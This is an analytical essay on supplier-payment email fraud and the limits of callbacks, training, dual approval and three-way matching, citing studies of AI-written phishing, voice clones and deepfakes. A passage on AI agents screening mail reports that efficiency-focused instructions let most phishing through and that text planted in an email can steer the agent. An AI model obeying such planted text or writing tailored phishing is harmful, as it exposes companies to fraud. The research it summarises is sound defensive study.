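Resilience comes closer, because it sorts every loss by what failed, but its categories don't show how often payment controls fail. Resilience counts a loss as social engineering if a particular person was deceived at a particular moment, and as a governance failure if a lasting gap in the company's policies or programmes existed before the attack. Governance failures made up 5.4% of losses in early 2026, but the category mixes failed payment controls with badly configured logins, excessive access rights and poor data practices. If a clerk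 at a company with a good callback rule skipped the call and paid, Resilience would presumably file the loss under social engineering, so the 5.4% would leave it out.

Fraud claims at companies with revenue of $25 million to $100 million rose by nearly a third in 2025. At-Bay says this is because such firms are large enough to be worth robbing but lack the approval and verification procedures of bigger ones. This is plausible, but At-Bay gives no figures for how many of the victims lacked these procedures. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the smallest firms, whose rate of fraud claims fell by about 8% even though they are unlikely to have better procedures.

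At-Bay did compare defences with outcomes for ransomware. It reported that 60% of the companies hit by the Akira gang had leading security software, and that the only ones to avoid full encryption also had people monitoring that software around the clock. At-Bay sells such monitoring, so its conclusion calls for some caution. A similar comparison for payment fraud would need records of whether the company required a callback, whether anyone made the call, and where the clerk found the number.

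Chubb describes one claim in which a new employee received an email that seemed to come from a longstanding machine supplier and changed the supplier's bank details without first phoning its office. The company lost more than $100,000 and recovered nothing from the bank or the supplier. A call would probably have prevented the loss, but a single claim cannot show how many firms made the call and lost the money anyway.

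The SEC's 2018 investigation examined procedures, but only at companies that had lost money. Measuring how much a control helps would require the same information about companies that received similar fraudulent requests and did not pay. Insurers are unlikely to have it, because a company that stops a fraud with a phone call has no loss to claim for.

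## Whether people or software can still recognise a false request

Researchers who send harmless fake requests can count the ones that people recognise as false, which insurers cannot do. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 with AI-written messages. Most measured whether people clicked a link or said they would, and it is easier to get someone to click than to change a supplier's bank details.

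### Emails written from public information

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the largest experiment, which sent one email to each of 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. A web search on each person's email address found public information about 4,010 of them. For most of these people, small AI models running on a single graphics card condensed up to five web pages into a profile, picked a plausible sender such as a conference organiser, and wrote a message to suit. A researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received a generic message written by either a person or an AI model.

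Staff clicked on 10.0% of the AI-personalised emails, 3.7% of the generic AI emails, 4.1% of the generic human-written ones and 24.2% of the personalised emails that the researcher wrote by hand. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate.

That comparison overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and those people clicked less. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which gives a fairer comparison.

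| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Some | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people about whom public information was available, roughly 7% clicked the generic email when AI wrote it and 5% when a person did. Personalisation therefore multiplied clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2. Each generic figure comes from only about 100 emails, so the estimate is rough. At three cents an email, personalisation would still be worth the money to a criminal.

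People with the longest profiles clicked least on the personalised emails. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so the recipient saw fewer familiar details. This matters for a fully informed attacker with a stolen mailbox, because having more material does not automatically make the emails more convincing. But these were small models, and the team got clearly better profiles in an informal trial with ChatGPT. The researcher who wrote emails by hand from the same kind of material got more than twice as many clicks, so the software had a lot of room to improve. The staff also knew that a test was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

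Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found that people clicked on fully automated phishing emails at the same rate as on emails written by human experts. They divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for emails an AI produced with human help. With about 25 people per group, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between the human experts and the software, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be luck. Two of the co-authors, Schneier and Vishwanath, want companies to stop trying to fix the user.

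### Emails written from workplace details

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used details closer to those a mailbox would contain. They asked 180 US workers for their employer, job title, duties, a colleague's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote each worker eight phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the employer's name alone to everything the worker had provided. The workers, who knew the emails were simulations, said they would open the link in 31.9% of the emails that named only the employer and 43.0% of those that used every detail. The rates for the two levels in between did not differ clearly from the employer-only rate.

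The workers' reasons are more useful than the percentages. One rejected an email because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of their job. Another pointed out that the company had no events coordination team. Many objected to the channel, saying a colleague would have sent a Teams message or phoned. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 counted against the email.

A fully informed attacker makes few mistakes of this kind because he knows who works on what and which business the two firms do by email. In the $180,000 case, the false request arrives in the same place as the genuine invoice.

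The workers also distrusted certain requests, such as those for passwords or sensitive documents. About three quarters of their comments on what an email asked for were negative. This distrust is more likely to work against an informed attacker, because it depends on the request rather than the writing, and a fraudster who writes well still has to ask for a new account number.

Personal detail also affected reporting. Among workers who would not have clicked, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, and the share who would only have deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. Deleting the email protects that worker, but the fraudster can still target others.

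Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used AI to write phishing emails from Instagram posts, then asked 70 people to rate messages for suspicion from 1 to 5. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. The people who rated the AI emails found genuine business emails slightly more suspicious, at 3.11 on average. The genuine emails came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and may have looked odd for that reason. The raters also didn't know the people whose posts the AI had used, so they could not have noticed wrong details about them.

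None of these four experiments gave the writer access to a mailbox, and none asked anyone for a payment, so how often a payments clerk would believe an email from a fully informed attacker is untested. That may not change soon, because a field test would mean sending workplaces deceptive messages about real colleagues, which is partly why Francia and colleagues chose a survey. However, a company could run the test on its own staff with its own mail.

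Until someone tests this, the safest guess is that clerks would do worse than the people in these experiments. A fraudster with access to the mailbox can avoid the errors that gave many of the test emails away, and can use an unpaid invoice as a reason for writing. But clerks who handle bank details may be warier than university staff looking at a conference invitation.

### Knowing how a colleague writes

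A clerk who has emailed the same account manager for years may feel sure of spotting an impostor, and tests of how well AI imitates particular people give some support for this. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, to write new reviews in the styles of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because they wrote consistently. Software then measured whether each imitation was as close to the reviewer's own writing as two of that reviewer's texts normally are to each other. For most of the models, most imitations were not.

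Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by reusing whole sentences and phrases from the samples. That is a kind of cheating for researchers studying imitation, but a good method for a fraudster. The fraudster can copy genuine text that already sounds right from the mailbox, including the supplier's sign-off, its standard paragraph about payment terms and the account manager's running joke about the weather.

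Other details make the result even less reassuring. The models saw only a small sample of each person's writing, while a mailbox holds hundreds of messages. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggled to imitate ordinary people from a few examples but, as Gupta and Ishihara note, they did better on emails and news articles than on blogs and forums. Both tests used software to judge the imitations, and Gupta and Ishihara cite other work in which human readers failed to notice an imitation. A request to update bank details may be only three sentences long, which gives a clerk very little style to judge.

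### What training achieves

In a controlled study of 12,511 employees, Rozema and Davis (2025) compared lecture-style and interactive training. According to Litvak's summary in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), neither produced a statistically significant fall in clicks on phishing emails, and every measured effect was tiny. A study of that size would very likely have detected a benefit large enough to matter to a payments team. Most treasurers in the AFP survey nevertheless rate their staff training as effective.

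In two training campaigns at Braunschweig in 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on a fake password email. In the new experiment, the click rate for a very similar email was 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may be getting better at recognising standard phishing, but they also mention holidays and dead accounts as possible causes, and the university had no untrained group for comparison. Any improvement didn't protect staff well from tailored messages, since the same workforce clicked on one in ten personalised AI emails despite a warning a week earlier.

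Payments teams need to learn never to change a supplier's bank details because of an email alone, however genuine it looks, and click rates are a poor measure of whether they have. Neither the 12,511-person study nor the Braunschweig campaigns tested whether training instils this habit. Francia and colleagues recommend teaching staff that personal details don't prove a request is genuine, and that they should verify requests through contacts they already have.

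### Cloned voices and forged faces

Research on voices has tended to test whether listeners can tell that a recording is artificial, but a clerk who answers the phone is trying to judge whether the caller is the person she knows. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* tested this by playing listeners pairs of clips and asking whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered yes in 83% of trials that paired a real clip with a clone of the same speaker. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners were not just saying yes to everything. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) reports an average of about 80% for clones, and that these listeners recognised AI recordings as artificial only about 60% of the time.

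These listeners were judging strangers' voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original speaker well, since people have robust memories of the voices of partners and friends. It adds that recognition of weakly known voices is error-prone. A supplier's account manager whom a clerk has phoned twice would have such a voice. In one experiment, however, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as a clone in only 37% of cases, according to the survey of earlier work in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026).

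It is no easier to tell whether a voice is AI or human in scam calls than in neutral speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short openings of scam calls. Half were AI-generated and half were read by human speakers from the same scripts. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had put these into the AI voices too. The sample is very small and the voices were not clones of specific people, so the exact figure means little.

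Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, have much better data. In their online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether clips were genuine or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players identified 71.2% of them, about the same as in a smaller version of the game in 2021, but 61.3% of those from commercial services, which a criminal can rent. They also accepted fewer genuine clips as genuine than in 2021, 64.1% compared with 72.7%.

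Suppose a payments team takes 1,000 calls from suppliers and one caller is a clone. Staff who judged like the players would have about a 70% chance of catching the clone, but would also doubt around 360 genuine callers. Real staff would doubt fewer callers because, unlike the players, they don't expect half the voices to be fake, but they would also miss more clones. In a July 2026 notice, the FBI still tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice, while conceding that a cloned voice and a real one can sound nearly identical.

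Seeing a face adds little protection against false requests. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies in which people's overall accuracy at detecting forged audio, images, video and text was 55.5%, barely above guessing.

The best-known loss to deepfake video was at Arup, a British engineering firm, in early 2024. According to CNN's report of the police account, a finance employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but put the doubts aside after a video meeting with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes that looked and sounded right. Press reports put the loss at about HK$200 million ($25.6 million), sent in 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and the fraud came to light only when the employee checked with head office.

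The Arup employee was right to doubt the email, but dropped that doubt because they believed a meeting was better evidence than an email, which was true until meetings could be forged. A company that tells staff to settle doubts about an email by video call is repeating the step through which Arup lost money. The check with head office did expose the fraud, but only after the money had been transferred.

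### A question only the real person could answer

A few months later an executive at the carmaker Ferrari detected an impersonation of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the executive had received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition from an unfamiliar number, whose sender claimed to be Vigna. He then received a phone call from someone who convincingly imitated Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent. The executive asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days before, and the caller hung up.

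The question worked because the caller did not know about the book. The press accounts don't make clear whether Vigna had recommended it face to face or in writing. The difference matters because, if the title had been in an email, an attacker who had read the mailbox could have answered. In Barracuda's test, an AI assistant with access to a chief executive's mail could find a pending wire on request, and it could presumably find a book title just as easily while the caller made small talk.

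Two executives at the same company talk in person, so they share plenty of knowledge that neither has written down. The manufacturer's clerk and the supplier's account manager may never have met, and nearly everything they have in common is in the thread, including the late delivery in March and the name of the account manager's dog. The clerk could ask about a phone conversation, if there has been one and both of them remember it. But an honest person may well forget, so a fraudster can plausibly claim to have forgotten too.

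The Ferrari question can still be worth asking, because a wrong answer is strong evidence of fraud. A right answer is much weaker evidence that the caller is genuine, but it feels like proof, so a clerk who has just heard the supplier's account manager mention the dog by name will be less inclined to hang up and dial the number on file.

### Software as the judge

Software can be better than people at detecting fake voices. The detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time. It caught only about 84% of the fakes from some newer speech systems, and they warn that detectors generalise poorly to unfamiliar systems. One of the two also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. If the error rate on genuine calls is close to the overall rate, the payments team with 1,000 calls would get about 55 false alarms. That is more manageable than 360, but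 somebody would still have to work out which alarms were real.

When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's commercial mail filter on 3,949 of the Braunschweig emails, it flagged only one. They point out that filtering gets easier when a campaign reuses details such as sender names. A filter would have no such repetition to detect if a fraudster wrote to one clerk from a supplier's real mailbox.

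A filter that checks each correspondent's writing style would be better suited to the hijacked mailbox, since it does not depend on the address. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) describes one that trains a separate small model on each sender's past emails and checks new ones against it. But the forgeries in the test were easy to spot. Some were emails by other people, and the rest were genuine messages that GPT-4 had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, which most readers would have noticed without help. The researchers considered asking GPT-4 to imitate the senders but decided against it because they wanted to be sure of getting a different style. The filter has therefore not yet been tested against an attacker who copies the supplier's sentences. It would also have to handle genuine senders who write in a hurry or have a colleague reply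 for them.

Companies are also starting to let AI agents act on incoming mail, so software sometimes decides what to do with a message before anyone reads it. Litvak tested 11 models in that role, each under ten sets of standing instructions. The models had to decide whether to follow or block a link in each of 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing. The instructions often mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when told to put security first, and 97% when told to put efficiency first.

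Instructions that made the models more cautious also caused more false alarms. The same change raised the false alarm rate by under 3 percentage points in one model and by 65 in another. Litvak considered four of the 110 combinations of model and instructions attractive enough to deploy, given how many honest emails the others would have blocked. A company therefore cannot assume that its own agent will perform well because its supplier uses a good model or because another firm's agent did well in a trial.

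More precise instructions helped up to a point. When Litvak told the agents which feature usually gives a phishing email away, the best combination caught 93.7% of phishing emails while blocking 3.8% of honest ones. When the phishing emails no longer had that feature, the agents' success rate fell by as much as half. Their written explanations show that they looked for the feature as instructed, found nothing wrong, and concluded that the email was safe. Litvak infers that better wording alone won't close this gap and that agents need facts from outside the email, such as the age of the sender's web domain.

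That fact would not help the manufacturer, because the supplier's domain is genuine and years old. Litvak's agents were also deciding about links, so the percentages don't measure how often an invoice agent would pay a fraudster, but the reasoning carries over reasonably well. Firms buy invoice software largely to pay faster, which is close to the instruction that produced the 97%. An agent that reads the $180,000 email finds the right address, the right thread, an invoice number that matches the purchase order and a writer who sounds like the account manager. Agents also have a weakness that human clerks do not. Researchers cited by Litvak have shown that text planted in an email can act as an instruction to the agent that reads it.

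The AI agent could catch the fraud by comparing the account number in the email with the one in the supplier record. Ordinary accounting software can make the same comparison, but it would flag legitimate changes as well as fraudulent ones. Somebody then has to find out whether the supplier really changed its account, which they can't do from the email alone, however carefully they read it.

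## Whether a second approver adds an independent check

When a clerk can't tell from an email whether a supplier has really changed banks, many companies ask a second person to approve the payment. They can reasonably expect that a fraud good enough to fool one careful employee will rarely fool two if the second looks at different evidence. But in a payments team, the second approver often has the same invoice and email, along with a note from the colleague who believed them.

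### A defence against dishonest staff

The rule that nobody should handle a whole transaction alone comes from auditing, where the main worry was theft by employees. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of US accounting and finance associations, publishes the framework on which most large American companies model their internal controls. COSO tells managers to separate duties that one person should not combine, and to use another control where a firm has too few staff to do so. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, adapts COSO's approach for government agencies in its Green Book manual. Under the 2025 revision, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, no one person should control every key part of a transaction.

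*A Conceptual Model for Segregation of Duties* (Kobelsky, 2014) defines the aim of segregation as dividing work so that no one person can both commit and hide an error or fraud in their normal work. Kobelsky found that theory, textbooks and company practice differed on which duties to split, and proposed a model that combines them. In a simplified version at the manufacturer that owes $180,000, a clerk would enter the payment, a manager would approve it and compare the records afterwards, and a controller would check that the manager had done both.

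Separating duties makes it harder for an employee to steal. A clerk who invents a supplier needs the manager to approve the payment and the controller to overlook it. GAO acknowledges that employees can still get around this by colluding, but a would-be thief has to find an accomplice, who may refuse or report him. According to Open Measure's *Segregation of Duties (Dictionary Entry)*, companies can make collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests.

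An outside fraudster doesn't need an accomplice inside the company, because the same email can persuade an honest clerk, manager and controller. The clerk has nothing to hide and attaches the email to the payment, which gives the manager a reason to approve it.

GAO lists phishing and automated attacks that use AI among the risks that agencies should consider. But when it explains why segregation of duties cannot stop all fraud, it mentions only employees who act together.

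Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder give a broader version of the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argue that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one because different people can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it (reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005). This protects against a false email only if the attacker has to deceive the two key-holders separately. If the manager approves a request because the clerk already has, the attacker only needs to deceive the clerk.

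David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) divides a purchase into authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment, with a different person doing each. This is meant to keep a company's records in line with the real world, which its computers can't observe. If the records show that 40 pumps arrived, and the staff are not conspiring, then 40 pumps probably did arrive, because somebody on the loading dock counted them.

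That works for pumps because the person on the dock has seen something the person paying the invoice has not. But none of the four sees the supplier's bank account. The manufacturer knows only what someone has told it about that account, and in the $180,000 case its information came from the fraudster.

### The arithmetic of two approvers

The value of a second approver depends on how she treats the requests that the first has already passed:

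chance both pass a fraud = chance the first passes it × chance the second passes what the first passed

Suppose one approver alone passes 20 of every 100 fraudulent requests. If a second approver is just as good and judges independently, she passes 20% of those 20, and 4 frauds get through. If she tends to trust her colleague and passes 90% of the frauds he passed, 18 get through, almost as many as with one approver.

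The table works through some other cases. All the percentages are invented, to show how the formula behaves.

| Arrangement | First approver passes | Second passes, of those | Frauds paid, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | – | 20 |
| Two approvers, fully independent | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Two approvers judging separately, some frauds much better than others | 20% | 36% | 7 |
| Second approver trusts the first | 20% | 90% | 18 |
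| Second trusts the first, and the first relaxes | 30% | 90% | 27 |
| Second approver confirms with the real supplier | 20% | 5% | 1 |

The third row shows why two approvers can fall short of the ideal even when both are diligent and never speak to each other. Suppose half of the frauds are crude and fool an approver 2% of the time, while the other half are good and fool him 38% of the time. The first approver passes 20 in 100 overall, but 19 of those 20 are good frauds, so the second sees a much harder set of requests and passes about 7 of them. A fully informed attacker would send only good frauds, and 38 in 100 of those would get past one approver and about 14 past both. That is more than three times the 4 that a manager might expect from multiplying 20% by 20%.

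In the fifth row, the first approver takes less care because he knows that someone else will check after him. Because the two approvers rely on each other, the company does worse than it would with one approver who knew that the decision was his alone.

The last row assumes that the second approver contacts the real supplier through a route the attacker does not control, and that this check fails in 5% of cases because she skips it or something goes wrong. She may be no better than her colleague at judging emails, but she is more likely to catch the fraud because the supplier can tell her whether the account number is correct, however convincing the email is.

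### Experiments with a second checker

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which two employees review false supplier requests, so it is unknown how often the second catches one that the first missed. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses. The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of them. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 of those cases (1%). In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the answer she had reached. Errors were about as common when nurses completed the required double-check as when they skipped it or only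 partly completed it.

When a clerk forwards a payment with the words "new bank details attached, all confirmed", the second approver's check is much like a primed check. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well they work. It does show that they were rare, even in a hospital that requires double-checking and with an observer in the room. I expect them to be no more common in a payments team clearing a long list on a Friday afternoon.

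A second check did more good in a small randomised trial. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient, and planted two mistakes. With a single check, 54% noticed that they had the wrong vial and 9% noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight. With a double check, 100% noticed the vial and 33% noticed the dose. The trial was too small to give precise figures, and the difference for the dose could be due to chance. Anyone can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but spotting a wrong dose requires redoing the calculation. A false account number is harder still to spot, because no calculation will expose it.

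People also seem to look less carefully at work that has already passed an inspection. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half of them checked boards that a robot had already inspected. Late in the task, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of them, while those following the robot found 3.3, although both groups spent about the same time looking. Approvers who follow a trusted colleague may behave the same way, which would give some support to the 90% in the table.

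The four-eyes principle, which requires two people to decide together, has a mixed record even against the corruption it targets. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports a laboratory bribery game in which pairs who had to decide together behaved more corruptly than individuals. In the pairs' messages, the prospect of profit crowded out concern for others. The players were not risking their jobs, so the result may not carry over to a finance department, but it is a reason not to assume that two people are always more honest than one.

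### What the three-way match stops

A three-way match uses evidence from outside the payments team, because the purchase order comes from whoever needed the goods and the proof of delivery from whoever received them. It protects well against several frauds, but not against the one in the $180,000 example.

| Fraudulent request | What the match turns up | Does it stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice for goods that nobody ordered | No purchase order | Yes |
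| Invoice for more goods than arrived | Quantities disagree | Yes |
| Second copy of an invoice the company has already paid | No unpaid delivery left to match | Usually |
| "Chief executive" orders an urgent wire for an acquisition | Nothing, because the wire bypasses purchasing | No |
| Genuine invoice with a new bank account | Order, delivery and invoice all agree | No |

The match fails in the last row because it only tests whether the manufacturer owes the money, and it does owe $180,000. Purchase orders don't normally include the supplier's bank account, and delivery notes don't need to, so neither document can be used to check the new account number.

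Reading the mailbox also helps a fraudster get past the controls in the earlier rows. Somebody who knows nothing about the manufacturer has to invent an order, which the match will probably catch, but somebody who has read the thread can wait for a delivery and bill for exactly what arrived. The match works much better against strangers, who are still the more common problem, than against a fully informed attacker. It is also weaker for services, because the proof of delivery for a month of legal advice may be only a manager's word that the lawyers did the work.

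Companies can add the bank account as a fourth item and compare the account on the invoice with the one in the supplier record. This catches a doctored invoice as long as the record is correct. Once the fraudster has persuaded someone to change the record, the false account will pass every later comparison. A bank reconciliation, in which staff compare the company's ledger with its bank statement, won't expose the fraud either, because both show $180,000 leaving on the same day.

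### What the insider cases can show

The largest body of data on anti-fraud controls comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional organisation for fraud investigators. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000. It was 55% lower where managers reviewed transactions and accounts ($84,000) than where they did not ($186,000), the largest difference for any of the 18 controls compared.

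This comparison doesn't prove that a second approver halves losses. Its cases exclude ordinary BEC, because ACFE defines occupational fraud as people misusing their own jobs to enrich themselves. Every case therefore involves at least one dishonest insider, and a fraud in which an honest clerk believes a false email doesn't qualify. The 18 controls also include neither segregation of duties nor dual approval, so the comparison doesn't measure them directly even for insider fraud.

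Another difficulty is that management review may reduce losses mainly by catching repeated theft sooner. The typical insider fraud lasted 12 months before anyone found it, and the figure was 10 months at organisations with management review and 18 at those without. If the thief took money at a steady rate, the shorter duration would account for most of the lower loss. Earlier detection is little help against a single diverted payment that leaves the receiving account within a day, though it would help more if the fraudster collected several invoices in a row.

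The comparison may also reflect differences between organisations that have little to do with the control. Companies with a code of conduct had median losses 50% lower than those without one, and companies with employee support programmes had losses 36% lower. A code of conduct probably doesn't halve losses by itself. Well-run organisations are more likely to have all these measures, and ACFE's medians don't separate the effect of one from the others. Every organisation in the data suffered a fraud, so the figures can't show how many frauds a control prevented.

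ACFE's figures on collusion bear more directly on segregation of duties. Frauds with one perpetrator made up 51% of cases and had a median loss of $55,000. The median was $125,000 for frauds by two people and $324,000 for frauds by three or more. ACFE suggests that people working together can bypass controls more easily, which fits the theory, though bigger schemes may simply need more people. Almost half of the cases involved an accomplice, which is a little worrying for anyone relying on accomplices being hard to find.

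Investigators also named the main weakness that allowed each fraud. In 33% of cases the organisation lacked controls, in 19% somebody overrode existing controls, and in 18% management review was missing. Only 4% of investigators chose a lack of independent checks or audits. These answers concern theft by insiders, and a survey of firms deceived by outsiders could produce a very different ranking.

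Among the organisations in the AFP survey that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 3% named an internal party as a source and 70% named BEC or fraudulent email. Insiders are probably undercounted, since their thefts take a year to find, but the gap is wide. Segregation of duties is still worth having against employees who would steal if they could, but its record against them is not evidence that it stops email fraud.

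### How approved payments went wrong

The nine companies that the SEC investigated in 2018 had levels of authority and rules for approving wires. Accounts by four law firms and an accountants' journal give more detail on how the payments got past these controls.

In the supplier frauds, criminals broke into the mailboxes of foreign suppliers and wrote to the companies' purchasing staff. According to Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, the criminals obtained details of real purchase orders and invoices, then asked for a change of bank account and attached doctored invoices. Purchasing staff passed the new details to the accounting staff who maintained the supplier records, and the companies then paid outstanding invoices into accounts the criminals controlled.

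The companies had split the work much as an auditor would want, with one department dealing with suppliers and another keeping the records. But the split may have helped the fraudsters, because accounting received the request from colleagues in purchasing, whom it had good reason to trust, instead of from a supplier's mailbox. Unless accounting contacted the supplier, it would have been treating an outside request as an internal instruction.

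The frauds by fake executives depended more on staff ignoring procedure. The SEC's report describes an accounting employee who got round a two-authorisation rule by telling unqualified subordinates to sign off the wires. Another misread the table of approval limits and believed he had authority reserved for the chief financial officer. In ACFE's cases the people who override controls are thieves, but these employees seem to have believed they were helping their bosses. Two of the staff who disregarded or misread the procedures were themselves executives, according to Kramer Levin's *SEC report warns of potential internal controls enforcement actions*.

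A subordinate makes a poor second approver because he has less information than the boss who is asking and more to lose by refusing. The chance that he approves what his boss has approved must therefore be close to 100%. A milder form of the problem arises when a clerk asks a busy manager to approve something the clerk has "already checked".

Later steps did not catch the fraud either. One company lost more than $45 million in 14 wires over several weeks before a foreign bank raised the alarm. In the supplier frauds, companies found out months later, when the real suppliers asked for their money, according to Breheny, Lawrence and colleagues in *SEC Investigative Report on Cybersecurity Emphasizes Internal Controls*. Almost none of the nearly $100 million lost was recovered, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *After investigation, SEC issues cyberfraud alert* (2018).

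The law the SEC was enforcing requires reasonable assurance that transactions happen with "management's general or specific authorization". A diverted supplier payment can meet that description on paper, because a manager with the right authority approved it. But she meant to authorise a payment to the supplier, and her signature doesn't establish whose account received the money. The SEC brought no enforcement action against the nine companies. It blamed the losses partly on staff who overlooked signs that the emails were unreliable (Gibson Dunn, 2018).

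At the AFP respondent's firm, the fake invoices went through "with all approval steps". If those steps included a three-way match, the fraudster must have billed for real orders; otherwise, a match might have stopped some of the invoices. Treasury's confirmation of the new bank details could have been the independent check, but the details were already in the system. Confirmation protects the money only if the firm cannot pay the new account until treasury has confirmed it.

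### When the attacker has stolen a login

Dual approval is much stronger when the attacker is impersonating an employee to the bank. Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers and sellers, used BancorpSouth's online banking service. In March 2010 criminals infected an employee's computer with malware, obtained the login and wired $440,000 to an account in Cyprus. The wire appeared to come from the employee, but nobody at the company had believed a false invoice or approved the payment.

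BancorpSouth had offered a setting called dual control, under which one user creates a wire and another, with a separate login, releases it. Choice Escrow had declined it in writing, explaining that often only one of the people who handled wires was in the office. The company sued after the theft, and in June 2014 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the bank. Under US wire transfer law, a customer can bear the loss if it turns down a commercially reasonable security procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under it. The court found dual control was reasonable for Choice Escrow.

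Dual control would probably have stopped this theft. A second employee would have found a $440,000 wire to Cyprus that no colleague had mentioned, and could have asked the first user about it. The first user had not been deceived and would have known nothing about the wire, so the question would have exposed the fraud. In the $180,000 case, the clerk would have confirmed the payment if asked, because the clerk had created it and was sure it was genuine.

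The protection also depends on the criminal holding only one login. If both employees approve wires from the same infected computer, the criminal may capture both logins. An administrator's account is a bigger weakness, because whoever controls it may be able to create a second approver's account. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, therefore includes granting and revoking access rights among the duties to separate in its *Implementing Segregation of Duties*.

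Stolen logins lead to fraud less often than deceptive email does. In the AFP survey, 8% of organisations hit by payments fraud reported an account takeover through a system breach or malicious software. A company that turns on dual control after reading about Choice Escrow has dealt with account takeover, but may wrongly believe it has dealt with deceptive email too.

### What the second person has to find out

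The second approver needs evidence about the bank account that comes from neither the email nor the colleague who believed it. For the $180,000 payment, the supplier should confirm the account through contact details the manufacturer held before the request arrived. She should take those details from the supplier record herself. If the clerk gives her a phone number with the invoice, he may have copied it from the fraudster's email.

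Asking the clerk whether he has checked is not enough, because he may have been fooled. In U.S. Bank's example, the colleague asked the controller, who had already been fooled. A note reading "confirmed with supplier" has the same weakness. If the manager can't call the supplier herself, she can at least ask which number the clerk dialled and compare it with the old record.

The best time for this check is when somebody asks to change the supplier record. By the time a payment reaches an approver, the false account is already in the record, so the payment matches it. A manager releasing 60 payments at once will mostly see names and amounts that she expects. Confirming every account would take her hours, and she would soon stop doing it properly. Changes are rarer. If 5% of a company's 2,000 suppliers change banks in a year, it has about two changes a week to confirm.

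Whoever confirms a change of payment account also needs the power to hold it up. The accounting system should keep paying the old account, or pay nothing, until that person has released the new one, and the person who entered the change should not be able to release it. This segregation of duties is useful against outsiders as well as employees because someone other than the deceived clerk has to act, but whether the company benefits depends on what that second person does.

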